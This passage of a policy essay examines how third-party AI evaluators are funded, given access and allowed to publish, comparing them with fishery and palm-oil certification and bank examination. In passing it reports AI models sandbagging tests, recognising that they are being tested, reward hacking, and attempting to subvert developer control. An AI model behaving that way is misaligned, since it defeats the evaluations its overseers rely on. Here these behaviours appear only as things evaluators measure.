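The more serious objection is about control. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. They propose that an independent nonprofit run the new fund, with input from industry and civil society. They cite the AI Safety Fund as a precedent because the Meridian Institute initially ran it independently.

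An independent manager is only as secure as its contract. Whoever provides the first money usually writes the charter and chooses the first board, and can decline to provide more. FSC's relationship with ASI has the same weakness. Developers could also influence the fund's work without interfering with any particular report, because the fund would decide who qualifies as an independent assessor and which methods to approve. A board sympathetic to developers could exclude a troublesome evaluator by requiring, for example, a track record that only the developers' existing partners have.

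A developer that disliked a report could also stop contributing. With five equal contributors, the fund would lose a fifth of its income, and its managers might begin to choose evaluators who were unlikely to drive a contributor away. The renewal problem would then affect the fund instead of the evaluator.

Better terms could reduce these dangers. Developers could commit their money for five years without a right to withdraw it. They could hold a fixed minority of the board's votes, much as FSC fixes each chamber's share, and have no vote on which evaluator examines which company. The fund could publish its reasons whenever it turned down an evaluator. If developers refused these terms, their refusal would suggest that they wanted the fund for the influence it gave them over evaluators.

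If the fund became the only large buyer of evaluations, evaluators would have to please it, and one that thought the approved methods were wrong would have trouble finding work. Separate philanthropic money would still be useful for tests the fund didn't want. The fund would also need an equivalent of Gujarat's repeat visits. Koivula and Tlaie mention the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks the work, but don't develop it. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the tests on a preserved copy of the model. In one way this is easier than checking a chimney, because a saved model doesn't change between visits. But paying evaluators for accuracy would be much harder, because there is often no agreed right answer to compare their results with.

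### Caps, levies and other buyers

Capping the share of an evaluator's income that can come from one client would require no new institution. With a cap of 15 percent, five developers could supply at most 75 percent of the evaluator's income, and the rest would have to come from donors, governments or other work. Losing any one developer as a client would then hurt the evaluator but not put it out of business.

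But a cap doesn't change what an adverse report costs the assessor. In the earlier example, the assessor still loses 400, from a larger total. A cap also doesn't help if developers all prefer the same kind of evaluator. Duflo and colleagues point out that leniency towards one plant can attract business from others, and Gujarat's limits on how many plants a team could audit, and for how long, hadn't prevented this. A strict cap would also shut out newcomers, because an evaluator's first client supplies all of its fee income. Any cap would therefore have to be phased in, perhaps from an evaluator's third or fourth year.

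Under a compulsory levy, developers could not stop contributing because they disliked the reports. Parliament or Congress could set the rate. But developers would then lobby over the rate and over who appoints the fund's managers, and a later government could cut the levy. A levy in one country would also miss developers based elsewhere unless the law tied it to sales in that country. Legislation also takes years, and voluntary arrangements would become harder to change in the meantime.

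Insurers have a better reason than most buyers to want accurate assessments, because they pay when something goes wrong. Koivula and Tlaie base their model on the inspection and insurance of steam boilers. After a fatal explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. This is a precedent for letting an industry run its own inspections only where members insure each other, because a lenient inspection of one boiler can then cost all the other owners money. Developers in a pooled fund wouldn't owe each other anything after a disaster.

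Insurance also works best for losses that are frequent and separate, and Koivula and Tlaie concede that AI risks may be systemic and global. If a policy covers $1 billion and an accident does $100 billion of damage, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $99 billion, which is the damage the public most needs an evaluator to prevent. Koivula and Tlaie want stronger liability laws to go with insurance, but a company can't pay damages beyond what it owns.

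Governments could buy evaluations directly, and so could the businesses that use AI. Short and colleagues' results give some support to having the customer pay. Thousands of businesses may use the same model, though, and each would rather read a report that someone else had bought. A government can buy one report for everybody, and it doesn't need the developer's repeat business. But it may want its own country's developers to beat foreign competitors, or depend on their models, and it can lose interest after an election. If several governments paid jointly, those motives would have less influence, but decisions would be slower.

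In a simpler arrangement, suggested by Gujarat's present rules, developers could keep paying, at a published rate, and give up only the choice of evaluator. An outside body would draw one by lot from those qualified for the type of test, since a biosecurity team can't stand in for experts in computer intrusion. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn the client's business. For a frontier developer, the term might be three years, with no renewal and no right to dismiss the evaluator early. Even if only two teams in the world are qualified, and the lottery therefore makes little difference, the developer still can't replace its evaluator after reading a draft.

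## Access to the company and control over what is published

Even an evaluator drawn by lot and paid from a neutral fund would need the developer's cooperation. The developer has to issue passwords, hand over the unreleased model and allow staff to talk to the evaluator. If it can withdraw this access at any time, the evaluator has an incentive to please it. If the developer also has a say over the final text, that incentive can affect what the public reads.

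### What an unpaid evaluator can lose

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the nonprofit's past evaluations, all unpaid, and whether the company took part in each. METR marks its work on GPT and Claude models as partnerships and its work on several DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement. METR could study those Chinese models without permission because anyone can download their weights, but it can't do so with a model that exists only on the developer's servers.

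Outsiders can test the public version of a closed model, but they may miss a lot. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its deployment, to see whether it would sandbag (deliberately do badly). The model answered correctly. But Apollo also read records of the model's reasoning, and in 52 percent of the samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control samples. A model that suspects a test may behave well for that reason alone. Apollo could find these signs only because OpenAI supplied the reasoning records.

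Developers sometimes refuse to give assessors access. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Developers could refuse a small nonprofit at least as easily.

METR has been unusually frank about how this affects its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. None of them had the right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But METR let participants withdraw without public disclosure at any point before they approved the use of their private information, so readers can't tell whether any other company took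 part and withdrew.

METR wrote that its need for strong working relationships with companies led to the silent exit option and to a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It said it also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". Careful authors cut weak claims, but METR may have cut those that would annoy a company and kept equally weak ones that would please it. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers have no particular reason to think they are wrong, but capture through small decisions would begin this way.

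### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic gave the team's six members workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, a point Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several other organisations.

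OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and OpenAI agrees the details with each assessor separately.

Apollo, which has the broadest task, is sending six people for four months to check four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception,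 manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut).

Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. It will study the insides of models to help those researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks much like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. A firm that refuses that much money is probably hard to intimidate, but work done mainly for the client is closer to consultancy than to assessment.

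| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Employee-like | Agreed separately for each assessment |
| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions, according to the October announcement | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
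| Disclosing limits | METR can say whether its findings depended on redacted material | Apollo Research can explain how redactions limit its conclusions |

Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is sensible but hard to enforce, since most unfavourable findings about internal systems also contain something confidential. Apollo is better protected by its right to tell readers what effect the redactions had. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to them as an essential part of the pilot.

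The rule on staff interviews is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from logs. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or grudge. It also lets OpenAI control whether Apollo can publish facts that staff know but that aren't in any log, such as why a manager overruled a warning.

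Delay raises a similar problem. OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Computer security researchers routinely allow this, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But that reason doesn't apply to a finding that a company broke its own safety policy, because attackers can't exploit such a finding. Developers also replace their models so quickly that a few months' delay can make a report obsolete. In its spring pilot, METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication, which left enough time to catch errors but too little to bury findings, and told them it was a notice, not a request for approval.

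OpenAI influences the methods too. Its September announcement named four areas it wanted assessors to work on, and its playbook asks those who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This request has a good technical reason, since a model given poor tools will look weaker than it is. An evaluator could adopt the advice on its merits, but would find it harder to ignore if it wanted an invitation to the second phase.

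### OpenAI's earlier pledge

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's promise by pledging that OpenAI would also give outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the November programme fell far short of this. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge, and fears that the company is backing away from it.

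An employee who notices something odd in a monitoring record can open the next file or ask the colleague who wrote it, while an assessor with scoped access has to request the next file and probably explain why. This takes time out of a six-week visit, reveals to the company what the assessor suspects, and lets the company decide whether the question is in scope. If the worst behaviour occurred in a training run that METR's first assessment didn't cover, the assessment won't find it, however good METR is.

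On the published terms, the critics are right that OpenAI has yet to deliver what Altman promised. OpenAI could reply that few of its employees can see everything, that it has called the current arrangement a first phase, and that four organisations with limited access may notice more than one with broad access. The last point has some force, but Altman didn't promise several narrow assessments.

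### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

The most substantial test of Anthropic's arrangements so far is METR's report of 5 November 2026 on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

METR estimated that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. It based this mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up was nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current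 acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

When METR included models from all developers, the calculated speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. It matters which explanation is right, because a speed-up of 1.4 is much less alarming than one of 2.

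Readers can't judge this for themselves from the report, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the missing details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts most need to see that kind of evidence, since they might interpret it differently.

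Which terms allowed this? The announcement of 15 October spoke of narrow redactions, but METR states at the top of the November report that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information". That is the right that governed the report, and it is about as broad as a redaction right can be. METR's work had begun two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had used the right and whether its findings depended on what was missing. The terms of METR's publications varied a good deal during 2026:

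| Publication | What Anthropic could do to the text |
| --- | --- |
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Redact non-public information or withdraw silently, but not veto the report |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 summary, 1 September | Review and edit it, with METR signing off the result |
| Review of Anthropic's case on misalignment, 20 October | Veto it or redact any part |
| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November | Redact any non-public information |

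Even so, access made a large difference. For the Mythos 5.1 summary, METR had ten working days of access to the model but relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and one interview. By November it had read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and could compare it with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

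The public wording was literally consistent with the private estimate, but nobody outside the company could have discovered the gap without reading both versions. Anthropic could have redacted METR's account of the gap, since the private version was not public. It chose not to, which is evidence that it didn't use the redactions simply to avoid embarrassment.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for a full copy of the report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't hand over the redacted material. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.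 Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, answered the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He said that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition before public safety.

That criticism is a little unfair, because people who worry about AI moving too fast have their own reasons not to publish advice on speeding it up. But Byrne's request shows that this is a weak reason to refuse confidential disclosure. Giving the full report to a committee that keeps it confidential won't speed up AI development, and neither would letting a second evaluator read it and say publicly whether METR's conclusions followed from it.

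### Criticism from a dependent evaluator

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic. METR (2026) found the evidence in the company's February risk report inadequate to show that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so that readers could see what it had thought of the report's first version.

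In October METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that dealt with misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their makers didn't intend. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they changed some wording, clarifications and a point of method during Anthropic's review of the text, but none of their conclusions. Then, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So a dependent evaluator can publish criticism that its host would presumably rather not read.

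It is less clear what would happen if METR found a high risk and said Anthropic should withdraw a model. METR hasn't had to report such a finding publicly. Both times it reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research, METR disputed some points but accepted the conclusion that mattered most commercially, that the risk was low. A company can tolerate such a review and may even benefit from it, because a critical review that ends in agreement is more persuasive than praise.

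A veto also distorts the public record, because readers see only the reviews the developer allows. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, four of them damning, and the developer vetoes three of the four. Readers see seven reviews, one of them damning, and may well take that one as proof that the evaluator is free to criticize. There is no sign that Anthropic has vetoed anything by METR, but an outsider couldn't easily tell. Evaluators who know about the veto might also soften a draft before the company sees it, so a veto could do harm even if it is never used. The October review was also lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so it is weak evidence of how METR will behave after months of sharing an office with the people it assesses.

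### Minimum conditions, and evidence as well as access

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedding in September, before either company had announced its terms. More than 100 people signed it, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR and Transluce. Besides independence and a variety of evaluators, the signatories want developers to meet three conditions:

- Transparency: evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. Any redaction process is limited in time and restricted to protecting critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
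- Protection from retaliation: companies don't sue evaluators over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can rely on keeping their funding.
- Access: evaluators see what the company's own highly privileged staff would see for the same kind of assessment, and can talk to relevant employees one to one.

OpenAI's scoped access does not meet the last of these on any natural reading. OpenAI also requires attestation for what employees say, which is hard to reconcile with public release of findings. Anthropic comes closer on access, but the right to redact any non-public information in METR's November report was much wider than the letter allows.

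The redactions Anthropic made might have been acceptable. It said it removed information that could help competitors, and a company could easily describe protecting such information as a critical interest in intellectual property. The signatories left this exception broad enough to cover much of the evidence on how fast a developer is progressing. It would help if "time-limited" applied to the redactions as well as to the process. Details of how much computing a developer used in 2026 will be far less useful to a rival in 2028, so METR could publish them then. Readers would eventually learn whether METR had judged well, and METR would know in advance that they would.

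The letter calls for candid conversations with staff, but its protection from retaliation covers only the evaluators. An engineer who fears for their job will say little, and an evaluator can't measure how much staff are withholding. Developers could give staff a written list of topics they may discuss with evaluators, along with a written promise not to punish anyone for honest answers on those topics.

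Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how outsiders can make sure that the access developers have promised produces useful results. For anyone else to benefit from that access, the evaluator must ask good questions, interpret the answers properly and publish enough for others to check. METR's test of GPT-5.4, described in OpenAI's playbook, shows how much can depend on interpretation. At first the model seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After people reviewed its successes and found that some came from reward hacking, the estimate dropped to about 6 hours. OpenAI recommends that reports show which successes the evaluator disqualified and why.

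Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI well enough to "verify" a company's claims about it. Outside scientists would still have to trust evaluators' honesty, but not their judgement. Publishing evidence would also expose incompetent or overly friendly evaluators, because other experts could see how they reached their conclusions. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

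Six weeks later METR published a report without most of its best evidence. Cotra had expected redactions and METR presumably wanted fewer of them, so this wasn't hypocritical. But the argument applies to METR too, because the public has to trust its judgement on this question. METR is careful, so readers should give some weight to its conclusion that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, but less than if the report included the data.

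### How far evaluators resemble bank examiners

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, and the two jobs are similar day to day. Examiners at a large bank may spend years there, see confidential records and get to know the staff. Like embedded evaluators, they risk becoming too friendly with the people they check.

AI evaluators have much less legal power than American bank examiners, who can demand a bank's records and question its officers under oath. The agency they report to can fine the bank, order it to stop a dangerous practice and remove its managers, and the bank can't dismiss its examiners. An evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI has only the rights the company agreed to. Gyges objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke at will, and nothing in the October terms resolves this objection. A contract could help a little, for example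 by fixing the length of access and letting the evaluator explain publicly why it left. But an evaluator that found a serious danger still couldn't order anyone to address it.

Evaluators can publish their findings, as METR does under its own name, whereas bank examination reports are usually confidential. Examiners don't need publicity because an agency with legal powers reads the full report. An evaluator's only sanction is what it can tell the public, so redaction weakens an evaluator more than secrecy weakens an examiner. If Anthropic removes evidence from a METR report, an official body may never see it. Byrne's committee has asked for such evidence twice and was still waiting in early December.

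## Complaints, objections and appeals

Liam Byrne's committee had no formal way to challenge METR's report on Anthropic, so he wrote letters and set his own deadline. By contrast, people who took part in a fishery assessment and doubt its result can file a formal objection under published rules, and the certifier has to deal with it before issuing a certificate.

Complaint systems suit a field where assessors are few and closely connected. Rules about shareholdings and past jobs reduce the number of eligible assessors, and a complaint system lets outsiders expose mistakes without doing so. Campaigners, competitors or villagers with a land claim can complain without being neutral, because somebody else decides the case. In New Zealand, ASI investigated two forest certifiers after residents and environmental groups complained, and found eight major breaches.

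### What the designers have to settle

Designers of a complaint system have to decide who may complain and what fee to charge. If anyone can complain for free, a company can overwhelm a strict assessor with complaints, but a high fee shuts out the people who live next to the forest. Designers also have to decide whom a complaint can be about. A farmer who says a plantation took her land has a grievance against the company and may want compensation. If she says the auditor never asked about the land, her complaint is about the auditor, and she needs a corrected report and perhaps a sanction.

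Deciding what evidence a reviewer may consider is harder. A reviewer who looks only at what the assessor had can judge whether the assessor reasoned well, but may approve a conclusion that newer evidence has overturned. Allowing new evidence makes a correct decision more likely, but it also lets complainants hold back their strongest evidence until the review.

The choice of reviewer depends on what the review is meant to check. A lawyer can tell whether an assessor ignored a document or reached a decision that makes no sense. To judge whether the decision was right, a reviewer needs roughly the same expertise as the assessor, and in a small field that may mean asking one of the assessor's former colleagues. The process also needs a remedy, which could range from correcting a sentence in a report to cancelling a certificate.

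### Nineteen objections to fishery certificates

Christian and colleagues counted 19 formal objections in the MSC's first 15 years. Only one stopped a certificate. Marine Scotland, a government body, brought it against a Faroese mackerel fishery after the Faroe Islands had left international talks and set their own catch limits. The 17 fisheries that held certificates despite objections were 12 percent of the certified fisheries with available data, but they landed 35 percent of the certified catch. (Pollock from the Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands accounts for over half of the contested tonnage, so the second figure depends heavily on one fishery.)

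Under the rules of the time, objectors had 15 days after the certifier's final report to file. The MSC then chose an adjudicator, typically a lawyer, from its own roster to decide whether the objection had a reasonable chance of success. Adjudicators therefore relied on the MSC for future work, much as certifiers rely on fisheries.

The fee for objecting was about $8,000, down from $15,000 in earlier years, although the MSC said the study had the fees wrong, according to WholeFoods Magazine. Legal costs were extra, and the MSC later acknowledged that parties often felt obliged to hire lawyers and that a case could take up to nine months. A Danish conservation society withdrew its objection to a mussel fishery because of the cost, and a local resident who objected to another never paid the fee.

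The test was also demanding. An objector could win by showing that "no reasonable certification body" could have reached the score on the evidence. Christian and colleagues write in their main text as if the objector also had to prove a serious procedural irregularity. But under the rules they reprint in their appendix, either ground was enough if it affected the outcome, and so was a mistake about an important fact or a failure to consider important information.

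Even these rules protect a certifier that is slightly generous on every score. Suppose one of the standard's three principles has ten indicators, and reasonable experts would score each anywhere from 73 to 81, most likely 77. If the certifier awards 81 every time, the fishery passes with an average of 81, although its most likely average of 77 is below the required 80. An objector who challenges the scores one by one should lose each time, because a reasonable certifier could have given any of them. If the adjudicator did cut one score to 77, the fishery would have to improve on that indicator within five years, but it would still pass with an average of 80.6. The objector would have to win on three indicators to stop the certificate.

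Adjudicators also seem to have disagreed about late evidence. When Oceana and the Monterey Bay Aquarium objected to the certification of Pacific hake in 2009, the adjudicator ruled that the certifier could ignore a new stock assessment that had come out during its work, before peer review of its report was complete. In a case about Antarctic krill that began later the same year, a risk assessment appeared near the end of the certifier's work. World Fishing reported that the adjudicator, Eldon Greenberg, found that leaving it out was a "serious procedural error" and told the certifier to reconsider five of its 31 scores. The cases may have differed in ways that justify both rulings, but an objector could hardly have predicted the outcomes.

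### Counting wins and losses

The MSC's employees Gutiérrez and Agnew replied to Christian and colleagues in 2013. In the rebuttal quoted in Footprint's *Sustainable fishing standard attacked by scientists*, the MSC argued that the researchers had misunderstood the purpose of objections. Adjudicators had sent nine of the 19 cases back to the certifier, which led to 13 new conditions (improvements the fisheries had to make to keep their certificates). The MSC said that the other fisheries had received lower scores and many recommendations. It is a little hard to believe that all of them did, since one objector had withdrawn over the cost and another hadn't paid.

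Both sides had a stake in the argument. Five of the study's eleven authors worked for groups that had filed or joined at least six of the 19 objections, and the MSC was defending its own procedure. The MSC also claimed, according to WholeFoods Magazine, that nobody had objected over the ecosystem effects of fishing for small species such as krill, but the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC) had objected on those grounds in 2009.

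Part of the dispute is about the word "upheld". Christian and colleagues use it for an objection that ended in refusal of certification, but adjudicators also uphold individual points within an objection. In the Ross Sea toothfish case, World Fishing reported that the adjudicator upheld four of ASOC's points because the certifier hadn't justified its high scores. The certifier had to amend its report, but the fishery still got its certificate. Megafishnet's *MSC Deputy CEO Responds to Criticisms of Ross Sea Toothfish Certification* covers the complaint that the certifier keeps the final decision even after losing. The MSC replied that its published procedure gives the adjudicator a limited function, which is accurate but doesn't show that the procedure is a good one.

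A later tally by the MSC covers 46 completed assessments that drew objections. Four in five led to some change in the assessment, and two fisheries failed to get certificates. More than a fifth of objections ended in agreement before a hearing. One of these agreements had a useful result that a count of refusals would miss. Objectors feared that a Chilean hake fishery's cables could trap albatrosses, and the settlement included equipment that pulls the cables under water.

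It's less clear how much the average change is worth, because the MSC's category includes both new conditions and minor rewordings of plans. Conditions don't always bring improvement either. Christian and colleagues cite a study that the MSC commissioned from MRAG, itself a certifier. In that study, 9 percent of fisheries rose to 80 or more on a measure of stock health, and another 9 percent fell below 80. MRAG attributed the drops to changes in the assessment method. If that's right, the earlier scores were too high by the newer method.

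A low success rate alone doesn't prove capture. Objectors may lose because the certifier was right, or because the test for upholding an objection is too strict for even an honest adjudicator to find in their favour. Few objections could also succeed in a good system, because a certifier that expects them will check its weakest scores before publishing. A second certifier could provide better evidence by scoring the contested fisheries without knowing the original result. If it failed a third of them, two refusals in 46 would look far too few.

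Competitors, as well as conservation groups, object to certifications. European tuna companies' associations objected to the certification of a Pacific island skipjack fishery. MSC's *Independent Adjudicator remands Russia Sea of Okhotsk pollock fishery determination* describes an objection by the At-Sea Processors Association, whose members fish for pollock off Alaska. Those members would have lost some of their advantage if Russian pollock carried the same label, but the adjudicator still sent the decision back to the certifier. Competitors can be effective at finding errors because they know the business and can afford lawyers, but they have no reason to look for errors that they also make.

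### ASI takes over most of the work

In February 2025 the MSC began piloting a different procedure. According to the MSC, an independent adjudicator now checks only whether the objector is entitled to object. ASI then screens each point and decides how to handle it. Where necessary, ASI investigates whether the certifier followed the assessment process correctly, and the certifier must respond to its findings and correct the report. ASI can refer a case back to the adjudicator, but the MSC reserves hearings for exceptional circumstances.

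Objectors must have taken part in the assessment, unless the certifier's mistakes kept them out. They have 15 working days to object, must write in English and must pay a fee, which the MSC waives only in exceptional circumstances. Each point must rely on information the certifier received during its work and must be one that could change the result or add a condition. The fishery may also object, for instance because it thinks a condition is too harsh.

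ASI's experts understand the standard better than most lawyers, and they can sanction a certifier that has done poor work. But ASI also accredits and monitors the certifiers, so an objection that exposes bad work may suggest that its own oversight was too weak. An independent adjudicator doesn't have this problem. But if ASI decides which cases reach the adjudicator, it controls how often outsiders examine its judgement.

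The MSC says that ASI reviewed 50 past objections and agreed with the adjudicators over 95 percent of the time. This may be weak evidence that the adjudicators were right, because 44 of the 46 contested assessments in the MSC's earlier tally ended in a certificate. Someone who voted to certify every time would have matched the final result in almost 96 percent of those cases. Agreement on each separate point would be much stronger evidence, but the MSC doesn't explain how it measured agreement. Neither kind of agreement would show whether the adjudicators had been too lenient.

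The new procedure faced a difficult case in February 2026, when the certifier LRQA recommended recertifying the krill operations of the Norwegian company QRILL and two others. ASOC and WWF-UK objected. In ASOC's *Antarctic Coalition Objects to MSC Certification of Antarctic Krill Fishery*, Christian, lead author of the 2013 study, complained of a "clear mismatch" between the certification and today's fishery. According to Ohlemeier's (2026) *Antarctic Krill Fishery Behind Aker BioMarine’s Krill Ingredients Recertified by the MSC*, a press release from a company that sells krill products, ASI published its final report on 6 November. That was about eight months after ASOC objected, though the MSC had expected most cases to take two or three months.

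El Tambor's *La pesquería de kril antártico vuelve a obtener el sello de sostenibilidad* (2026) reports that ASOC's objection led to two new conditions. The fishery received its certificate on 12 November. Mongabay's *Antarctic krill fishery receives sustainability certification despite concerns* (2026) reports that ASOC thought the decision overlooked recent events, including the fishery's early closure two years in a row after reaching its catch limit of 620,000 tonnes. The objection couldn't have included the second closure, which came in August 2026, months after ASOC had objected. The company answers that the limit is only about 1 percent of the estimated krill in the area. Annual audits can cover later events, but by then the objectors can no longer delay the certificate.

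### Palm oil and the auditors nobody watched

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), founded in 2004, certifies plantations and has nearly 5,000 members. It has had a complaint system since 2006. By 2013 its members were unhappy enough with it to pass a resolution calling for a strict separation between the RSPO's executive and the handling of complaints. Indonesian and other campaign groups had drafted the resolution. The RSPO later published a review that describes this history.

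A complaints panel made the central decisions, but Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Complaints System of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO)* (2016) explains that the scheme referred complaints about certification to the accreditation body or the certifier. A villager who thought an auditor had ignored a land dispute could therefore find the auditor's own firm handling the complaint. The study also found significant gaps in the RSPO's ability to settle individual disputes.

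The most influential challenge to the auditors came from outside the complaint system. In 2015 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group in London, and the Malaysian organisation Grassroots published *Who Watches the Watchmen?* EIA's press release was headlined *Dodgy auditors undermine palm oil group’s ‘sustainability’ claims*. Within days, most RSPO members voted for a resolution to improve the quality and oversight of auditors. Tomasz Johnson, who wrote the report, told EIA that the vote was reassuring but that its value depended on what the RSPO did next.

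A second EIA report in 2019 concluded that the RSPO hadn't done enough. Adam Harrison, a former member of the RSPO's board, then reviewed the matter, and *Sustainable palm oil watchdog’s credibility questioned by independent review* presents his findings as support for EIA's criticism. A former board member isn't fully independent, but his criticism is more persuasive than a favourable review from him would have been.

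The RSPO adopted new complaint procedures in 2017 and later hired a consultancy, The Remedy Project, to review them. Its *Recommendations Report* (2025) proposed restructuring the system to make it more independent, legitimate and efficient, just over 11 years after members had asked for impartiality and transparency. This history suggests the reforms achieved less than members wanted, though it doesn't measure how much the audits improved. EIA was judging the response to its own report, and a consultancy asked to explore a new system was likely to find faults in the old one.

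Communities also need practical help to complain. Forest Peoples Programme's *The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) Grievance Mechanism* explains the process to them. A procedure with fair rules can still favour companies if they have lawyers and communities have to learn the rules from a guide.

In its 2026 article on ASI, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) names dispute handling as an area where certifiers still need attention. FSC evaluates ASI partly by how many complaints ASI has closed. On that count alone, ASI would do as well by rejecting complaints as by resolving them. FSC could ask complainants a year later whether anything had changed.

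### Challenging an AI evaluation now

Bak-Coleman's essays on the AI Evaluator Forum were in effect a complaint that named reports and identified specific omissions. In the MSC's system, a complaint about a certifier's conduct goes to the certifier and then, if necessary, to ASI. Nobody in AI evaluation had the power to rule on whether a checklist was incomplete or to order a correction.

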